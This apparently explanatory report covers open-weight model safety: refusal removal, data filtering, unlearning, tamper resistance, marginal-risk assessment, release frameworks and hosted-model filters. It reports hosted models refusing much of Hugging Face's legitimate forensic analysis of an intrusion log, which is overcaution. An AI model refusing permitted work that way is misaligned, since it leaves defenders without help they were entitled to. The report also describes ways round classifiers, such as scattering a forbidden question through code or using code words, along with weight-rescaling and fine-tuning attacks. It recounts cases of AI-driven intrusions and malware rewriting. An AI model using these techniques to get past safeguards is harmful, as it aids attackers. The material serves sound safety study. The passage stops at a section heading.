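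These tests support the claim that leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards than hosted American products, but not the claim that distillation caused the difference. American agencies have accused DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot of distillation, yet the three companies' models differ a good deal in how they respond to malicious requests. None of the tests compares the refusals of the same base model trained with and without a teacher model's answers.

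Distillation may affect what a student model can do more than what it refuses to do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse than American models at developing exploits. This is possibly because a teacher model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier no examples to train the student on. The student would then be worse at writing exploits but no more likely to refuse requests for them.

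### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals can be removed so easily, a developer might do better to publish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a model withstands before its safeguards fail or the missing knowledge returns. *Deep Ignorance* provided the strongest early evidence that developers could make models tamper-resistant. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the data before training.

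The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 biology documents. The strict version deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the shorter final stage, a milder version sent suspicious documents to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

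O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge but aren't dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on this format, but their general knowledge didn't decline.

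Next, the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant, while earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

We can put a rough price on that attack. It took 17 hours on two H200 chips, so at $3 per chip per hour:

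2 × 17 × $3 = $102

The attacker also has to collect the text, but anyone serious about building a weapon could easily afford $102. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models withstand far more further training than other models do, but a well-funded group could attempt much more than that.

### The same model in a different form

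In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether missing knowledge is what makes a model resist tampering. Two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers yet learn at very different speeds.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how. Suppose its output is a × b. With a = 1 and b = 1 the output is 1, and with a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is also 1. A small training step that aims to raise the output changes it by approximately

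η × (a² + b²)

This comes to 2η for the first pair and about 100η for the second. The second model therefore learns about 50 times faster, although the two models' answers are indistinguishable.

Rosati and colleagues applied a rescaling of this kind, which takes little compute, to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and fine-tuned them on questions from the same biology test. The table gives average scores after 293 training steps.

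| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the filtered model's weights erased its disadvantage on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the unfiltered model in the opposite direction, which made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for the form of the weights.

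Their own figures don't fully support that. The scores on new questions are a better measure of recovered knowledge, and there rescaling closed about 9 of the 15 percentage points between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining gap is uncertain because each model had three runs and scores varied by several points. The test also stopped after 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues continued for 10,000. But the result shows that an attacker can easily overcome much of the early resistance, and that developers can't infer how long a model's resistance will last just from what they left out of the training data.

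### What the prompt can put back

A model can also use dangerous knowledge it didn't learn in training if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one. Models trained on filtered data did well on these questions.

This matters more now that people connect models to search engines and let them work for hours. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is so easy to find, a person could get it without the model. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a project that combines hundreds of papers, because a capable model may be able to put together material that its user could find but not understand.

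Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for simple tendencies such as producing abusive text. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because the same knowledge lets a programmer repair a flaw or exploit it. A model with no knowledge of security flaws would be safer but worse at programming, so few companies would want to sell it.

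O'Brien and colleagues also tried a bolder version of the idea, adding false biology to the training text. It didn't help much, and in many cases the models scored higher on the biology test afterwards. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

### Making a finished model forget

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch, so it can't be applied to an existing model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever the subject comes up and is meant to leave its other processing unchanged.

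In ordinary tests, O'Brien and colleagues found circuit breaking about as effective as filtering the training data. Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the test included a passage containing the answer, because the model had trouble using the information in it. But circuit breaking quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on the same text. A plausible explanation is that harmless text can disrupt a mechanism that suppresses knowledge without supplying the facts that filtering removed.

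Other researchers agree that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse it, and Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten unrelated examples were enough. A prompt can also restore removed knowledge if the model is good at learning from the text it is given.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking, and the combination resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone. But every defence they tested failed when they fine-tuned the model and also gave it the relevant passage.

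### Suppressing a subject during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, moved the forgetting into the original training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and first filtered out most medical text. Normal training changes the weights w to reduce the loss L on the remaining text:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

After every 50 such steps, they took one step on some of the removed medical documents, in the opposite direction:

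w ← w + cη∇M(w)

Here M is the loss on the medical text, and c sets how strong the suppression is. The first kind of step makes the model better at ordinary text, and the second makes it worse at medicine.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
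|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression helped more in larger models. In the largest, undoing it took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, while unlearning after training added little at any model size. General ability declined only a little, although the largest model lost slightly more knowledge of biology than it did under filtering alone.

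The absolute amounts are small. If a research paper has about 5,000 tokens, 2.09 million tokens is around 400 papers, which a graduate student could download in an afternoon. Filtering alone failed after about 20 papers. Both amounts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests with medical questions, the largest suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of a much longer attack.

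### Training that anticipates tampering

Some researchers leave the knowledge in place and try to make the safeguards themselves harder to remove. During training, they repeatedly simulate an attack on the model and adjust the weights so that the attack works less well. In simplified form, they look for the weights w that minimise

U(w) + λ × H(A(w))

U is the loss on useful tasks, A(w) is the model after the simulated attack, H measures how harmful that model is, and λ sets how much the developer cares about harm compared with usefulness.

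Some defences for open-weight models are designed to resist fine-tuning, and they protect mainly against that kind of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two of them, TAR and SEAM. With the defences in place, harmful requests succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, but simple attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the success rate to between 16 and 97 per cent, depending on the case. The models still had the knowledge needed to answer the requests.

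The same paper proposes adding abliteration to the simulated attacks. This lowered the success rate in every setting, but never to the level of an unattacked model. Developers may be able to keep adding attacks, but only until release, while attackers can keep looking for new ones afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because it was expensive and delicate to run, and earlier tests had found that it damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

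### What developers have tried at frontier scale

Nobody has publicly shown that any of these methods works on a frontier model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are among the largest in this research, but Amazon's Ergo has about 160 times as many weights as they do. Results from smaller models could understate or overstate how well the methods work on larger ones. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that suppression may get stronger with size, but a larger model may be better at piecing together missing knowledge from harmless text or learning it from a prompt.

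Several leading developers say that they filter dangerous material out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, the best-known public test of the method at this scale. They think the outcome may depend heavily on how a developer does the filtering. This is hard to judge because companies publish so little about their methods.

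Other ideas are at an earlier stage. Tse and colleagues describe a method that gathers selected abilities into separate parts of a model during training, so the developer can leave those parts out of the version it releases. Researchers have shown this only in small models. Encryption that would let a model run only with the developer's permission is also untested at frontier scale.

The lack of evidence probably has more to do with the difficulty of testing filters than with the cost of filtering, which added less than 1 per cent to the computing in *Deep Ignorance*. A fair test needs two large models, one trained with the filter and one without, and only a few companies can afford to train even one. A developer may also find out only after training that its filter failed, and would then have to choose between starting again and releasing the model anyway.

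## How much misuse an open release adds

A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights should assume that some people will run it without safeguards. How much harm this adds depends on what those people could do before. Someone who wants to write fraudulent emails can already use older open-weight models and hosted chatbots, so one more model may make little difference.

### Counting only the extra harm

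Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure it against hosted models and older technology such as web search. It is a simple difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A count of crimes committed with a model is weak evidence about whether publishing it did harm. Suppose criminals use a new model in 400 successful frauds in a year but would have committed 350 of them anyway with other tools. The release has added 50 frauds. If banks also use the model to stop 70 frauds that would otherwise have succeeded, there are 20 fewer frauds than there would have been without the release.

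Kapoor and colleagues, who include staff from Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub as well as academics, divide the comparison into six steps. The table applies these steps to automated searches for software flaws, one of their two worked examples.

| Step | What to establish | Automated search for software flaws, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
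| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers have long had software that searches for flaws |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Defenders use the same software, pay for bug reports and add several layers of protection |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of a criminal succeeding with an open model |
| New defences | How easily defenders can adapt | Models can help defenders find and repair flaws too |
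| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models don't tip the balance towards attackers |

On this basis Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in 2024. The assumptions in the last row are much less safe now. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the progress of two hosted models from that April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps AISI had seen. Marginal risk has to be reassessed as models improve, so the 2024 judgment can't be carried over to 2026.

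Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. The biology study, for example, showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. A lack of evidence for marginal risk also doesn't show that the risk is low.

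How much misuse an open release adds also depends on the attacker. A model might raise an amateur's chance of success from 1 to 10 per cent and add nothing for a state laboratory. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that safety tests routinely leave the attacker undefined. Two developers could then test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions because one imagined a student and the other an intelligence service. Zhang proposes that developers state the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing starts.

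### When small steps add up

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of a dangerous task. Five developers then publish models one after another, each scoring 2 points higher than the best open-weight model before it.

| Release | Score | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 46 | 2 | 6 |
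| Fourth | 48 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 50 | 2 | 10 |

If every developer publishes whatever adds less than 3 points, all five releases go ahead. The same rule would block a single release that went straight from 40 to 50, although the public ends up with an equally dangerous model.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" scenario. They argued that a company or regulator must first decide how much total risk it will tolerate, and then measure each release against that fixed limit. With a limit of 47 points, the fourth release would not have gone ahead.

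A fixed limit works only if nearly every developer able to reach it respects it. If a rival has already published a model that scores 50, holding back one that scores 48 protects almost nobody, and the cautious developer loses customers. Any developer can apply the marginal test by itself, which is the main reason the test is popular with companies and also why it can't stop a gradual rise.

The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the model does. The fifth model adds 2 points over the best earlier open-weight model, perhaps 30 over a web search, and nothing over a hosted model that scores 70. The comparison with the hosted model makes the release look least risky, but an attacker who uses the hosted model has to get past filters and may lose the account. Zhang notes that developers' results are comparable only if they use the same baseline, and that shared baselines are hard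 to establish.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Most developers had tested only whether their open-weight models refused harmful requests, which matters little if people can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model for harm. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

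They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it separately in biology and in hacking.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering questions from several specialist collections. In early trials, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. So the researchers had o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

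They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
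| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well on average as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

To improve the model's hacking, the researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text. The training barely helped. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters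 of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but on a live network somebody would probably notice.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's release might add a little biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, but no significant cybersecurity capability. This finding contributed to the company's decision to publish.

Some choices in the test make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. The comparison with o3 makes gpt-oss look less dangerous. OpenAI's customers used o3 with its refusals and under monitoring, but the test used a version without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get out of it. The release would have added more compared with what attackers could more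 easily obtain.

OpenAI also designed and ran most of the test on its own product, although it brought in SecureBio. OpenAI used limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a determined group might have got further. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

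The result applies to one model in 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them adding much risk. In AISI's 2026 tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, then stalled. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and OpenAI used different networks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but open-weight models had clearly become more useful to an attacker in less than a year.

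### Crime with open-weight models

There is little public evidence of serious crime with open-weight chatbots. In 2023 criminals could buy access to WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software that was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Casper and colleagues cite later research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. But an advertisement on a criminal forum doesn't show that the product works, and Kapoor and colleagues found it unclear whether the products advertised for finding software flaws used open models.

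Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning is reasonable because such misuse is hard to identify. In July 2026, for example, an automated attacker got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still couldn't tell whether it ran on a hosted or an open-weight model.

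According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the attack was driven by a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. If the attacker had used downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to check, and Hugging Face might never have found out which model was used.

The harm from open release is best documented for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Kapoor and colleagues' second worked example is sexual images of real people made without their consent, for which they found the marginal risk already considerable in 2024. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, and an older automated tool had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people can fine-tune an open model on pictures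 of a particular person and share the result, so others need no skill to use it. The models run on an ordinary laptop, which makes withdrawing them practically impossible, though Kapoor and colleagues think it is feasible to act against websites that distribute versions made for this purpose. The image itself is the harm and often shows how somebody made it, which gives investigators an advantage they lack with text.

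### Misuse of hosted models

Much more is known about misuse of hosted models than of openly released ones, because the developers of hosted models can see it. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that about 560 of them (67.3 per cent) had used AI to write malicious software.

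Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes what the more ambitious attackers achieved. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, in areas including state surveillance, weapons software and biological research. The hacking cases best show how much a model can add.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had Claude check whether security products detected its malicious software. If any did, Claude changed the software until they no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to recognise a hostile program, because the attackers had to write a new one, but automating the rewriting takes much of that time away.

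Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, had Claude search around the clock for flaws in network equipment and collected more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. A single French-speaking activist used Claude to break into the systems of European political organisations and took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks.

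These are the most striking cases from eight months, and Anthropic says they aren't typical. The company also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. But the report is embarrassing enough that Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the damage.

The cases affect the estimate of marginal risk in two ways. First, attackers can do a great deal with hosted models despite the safeguards, so the harm without an open release is far from zero. Second, the developer of a hosted model can respond to misuse. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned victims and the authorities, and used what it learned to improve its detection. It could have done none of this if the attackers had run the model on their own computers. But the bans often came late. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company before they were banned.

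The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely through stolen Claude API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. They all used stolen access even though good open-weight models were free to download at the time, which suggests that they found Claude better for the job. But a stolen key also gives an attacker free computing and makes the activity look like the victim's, which a downloaded model can't do. Anthropic also sees only the attackers who chose Claude, so its report can't show how many others chose an open-weight model instead.

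If the quality of hosted models was the main attraction, attackers will have less reason to steal keys as open-weight models catch up.

### How far open models lag behind

The gap between the best hosted and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Once a hosted model can find a new kind of software flaw, software companies can use it to repair their products before an open-weight model without safeguards can find the same kind of flaw.

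AISI measures the gap by how long ago the best hosted models performed as well as a new open-weight model does now. The research group Epoch AI makes similar estimates for hacking, in *Open-weight models*, and for general ability, in its capabilities index. The table also includes Raschka's comparison from December.

| Source | Models compared | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
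| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 estimate | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

Open-weight models are closer to the leading models in general ability than in hacking. Kimi K3 did better at hacking than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder, but was still far behind the leading American models. It is less clear that the gap in hacking is still closing. Epoch AI's figure for the gap with GLM-5.3 is no smaller than AISI's for its predecessor, though the two organisations use different tests.

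If GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best hosted models when it was announced in August, it matched those of January or February, before the big jump in April. The first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview will therefore be a more serious test of open release than any so far. AISI expressly declined to predict when one will appear.

The price of running a model matters as well as its ability. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Repeated attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

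AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. But nobody was defending its simulated networks, so a model that completes 11 steps there might set off an alarm at the second step in a well-run bank.

### What people gain from open weights

Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework for assessing marginal risk doesn't compare that risk with the benefits of a release, or include what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed.

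Much research on AI safety depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Rosati and colleagues could test the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* because they had the weights. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's claims about a hosted model so thoroughly. Once a developer retires a hosted model, nobody can repeat the earlier experiments on it.

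Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company.

Open weights also help smaller companies compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimate the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 family from the computing it took, at early 2024 rental prices:

3.3 million chip-hours × $1.80 ≈ $6 million

A startup that builds on Llama 2 avoids that expense. It can also adapt the model to a language or profession that large developers neglect. But open weights do little to reduce the concentration of power among the companies that make chips and rent out computers. The developer of an open-weight model also learns less from its users than the developer of a hosted one, because their conversations don't pass through its servers.

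The best-known case of defence is Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion. To work out what the attacker had done, the company wanted a model to analyse the 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable through the API, but they "refused a large part of that work", according to the company's later report, quoted in Fortune. The records were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

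Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

The case is good evidence that open weights can help defenders when time is short. Hugging Face earns its money from open models, but it said the incident wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted ones. A developer could reduce the problem by giving known security teams access with fewer restrictions. GLM-5.2 was equally available to attackers, but this attack came from OpenAI's own models, so open weights helped only the defenders in this instance.

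### How developers decide

OpenAI set an early precedent by releasing GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it published a version with 124 million weights but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

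This approach, called staged release, gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions and work on ways to detect machine-written text. It didn't stop two graduate students from publishing their own reproduction of the full model in August. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so we can't tell from its release whether staging would reveal a dangerous model in time. Few developers would wait nine months today, when the strongest open-weight model can lose its lead within weeks.

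The most detailed guide for such decisions is the framework Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, in which Tse and colleagues base the judgement on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources |
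| Enabling capability | What a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do after fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm |

A release crosses the threshold when the combined dangers in the first three rows exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release one year could therefore be acceptable the next if defences have improved. An open release gives every kind of user access to the model at once, which is one reason Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for such releases.

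The developer then puts the model into one of three zones. If the model is in the green zone, the developer may publish the weights. A model in the yellow zone calls for a restricted or staged release, for example through an API or to approved researchers. If the model is in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. A separate framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory defines the red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

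To show how strict Tse and colleagues' criteria are, we apply them to four actual releases. The zones in the table are our reading of the criteria, because Tse and colleagues did not classify these releases.

| Release | Evidence of danger | Plausible zone | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No strong evidence of misuse | Green | Published in full after nine months |
| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Little more capable than other open-weight models, even after fine-tuning for harm | Green | Published |
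| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four to seven months behind hosted models at hacking, and willing to develop exploits in American government tests | Green or yellow | Published |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Z.ai withheld the weights because of its hacking ability | Yellow | Published after two weeks of testing |

The framework would probably not have stopped any of the four, though it might have delayed GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 is the hardest case. A model belongs in the green zone only if its risk remains broadly acceptable even after others strip its safeguards or fine-tune it for harm. A version of GLM-5.3 without refusals would keep the hacking ability that had worried Z.ai. Two weeks of testing could have shown that the model was less dangerous than Z.ai feared, but couldn't have made it less capable. On a strict reading of the framework, Z.ai should have kept the weights private until it could show that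 the risk from the worst version was acceptable.

Tse and colleagues instead present GLM-5.3 as a good example of a staged release. They report that Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations, but they don't say what result would have led it to withhold them. Without such a condition, staging only delays a release. Z.ai helped write the framework, and a company is unlikely to write rules that its own latest product would break.

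The four dimensions have no scale either. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement, so two honest developers could easily disagree about the same model. Resilience is especially hard to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found little concrete evidence on how well measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA work against harm from AI. Because nobody has the data to show otherwise, a developer that wants to release a model can assume that society will cope.

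The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the hosted frontier. This saves effort on harmless releases, but a model can qualify just because hosted models have improved, even though it is no less dangerous than before. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up and ask developers to review their thresholds periodically, but they don't say how large the total may become.

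The framework still improves on common practice. A developer that followed it would test what attackers could turn a model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and would consider options between full release and none. But the developer would still make the decision, and it has already paid for the model and may lose customers if it waits. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies count restricting open releases among the strongest safeguards available, yet have no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict a release.

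## How developers control who uses a hosted chatbot

The controls on a hosted model, such as filters and account bans, fail when the developer misjudges a request or is wrong about who sent it.

### From sign-up to ban

Suppose a man wants a chatbot's help with ransomware, a program that locks a company's files until the company pays. The developer has up to seven chances to stop him.

| Stage | What it can catch | What gets past it |
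|---|---|---|
| Account and region check | Known abusers, and people who connect openly from an excluded country | New accounts, borrowed payment cards, and VPNs, which route traffic through another country |
| Input filter | Plainly harmful requests, before the model answers | Disguised requests, or ones split into harmless-looking pieces |
| The model's own refusal | Requests whose harmful purpose is clear from the conversation | Jailbreaks and false stories about who is asking |
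| Output filter | Harmful answers, however innocent the request looked | Answers in code words |
| Logging | Nothing by itself, but it keeps the evidence | Anything older than the storage period |
| Later review | Patterns across many requests | Activity spread over many accounts |
| Ban | Further use of that account | Answers he already has, and his next account |

An internet address shows roughly where somebody is, but not their citizenship. When an American order in June 2026 restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, everyone lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

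Filters that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs separately can miss harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes examples from Anthropic's own tests. Attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and told the model to join them up. They also had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless to a filter that hadn't seen the question.

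Developers that store past requests can review them to catch someone who asks for the parts of an attack one at a time. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and partners' cloud services.

### What the filters stop, and what they cost

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic and cover filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an input filter and an output filter together raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. The filters added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

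Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost by using the protected model's own calculations. A linear probe takes the numbers that represent the text inside the model, a₁, a₂ and so on, multiplies them by weights it has learned from harmful and harmless examples, and adds them up:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here b is a learned constant. The estimated probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of −4 means about 2 per cent and a score of 2 means about 88 per cent. The software averages the score over several tokens so that one odd word doesn't block an innocent answer. For a model with 27 billion weights, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate filter model.

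If the probe's score is high enough, a second, larger filter scores the question and answer together. This happened for about 5.5 per cent of real traffic. The final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack four versions. They counted a vulnerability as serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

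| Filters | Cost relative to the first row | Real requests refused | Serious holes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

If the filters in the first row cost about as much as those of 2025, the newest ones add less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the model. It is less clear that they are safer. At the first row's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious holes on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time, so luck could explain the difference. Expert testers outside the paid programme also got the version in the third row to answer all eight questions, though this took a lot of work and automated tools.

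Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised the questions and answers using the methods of two of the attacks, its score fell to 32.3 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other. An attacker may therefore get an answer that is wrong in an important detail, though a better disguise might avoid this.

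### Why cyber filters block so much more

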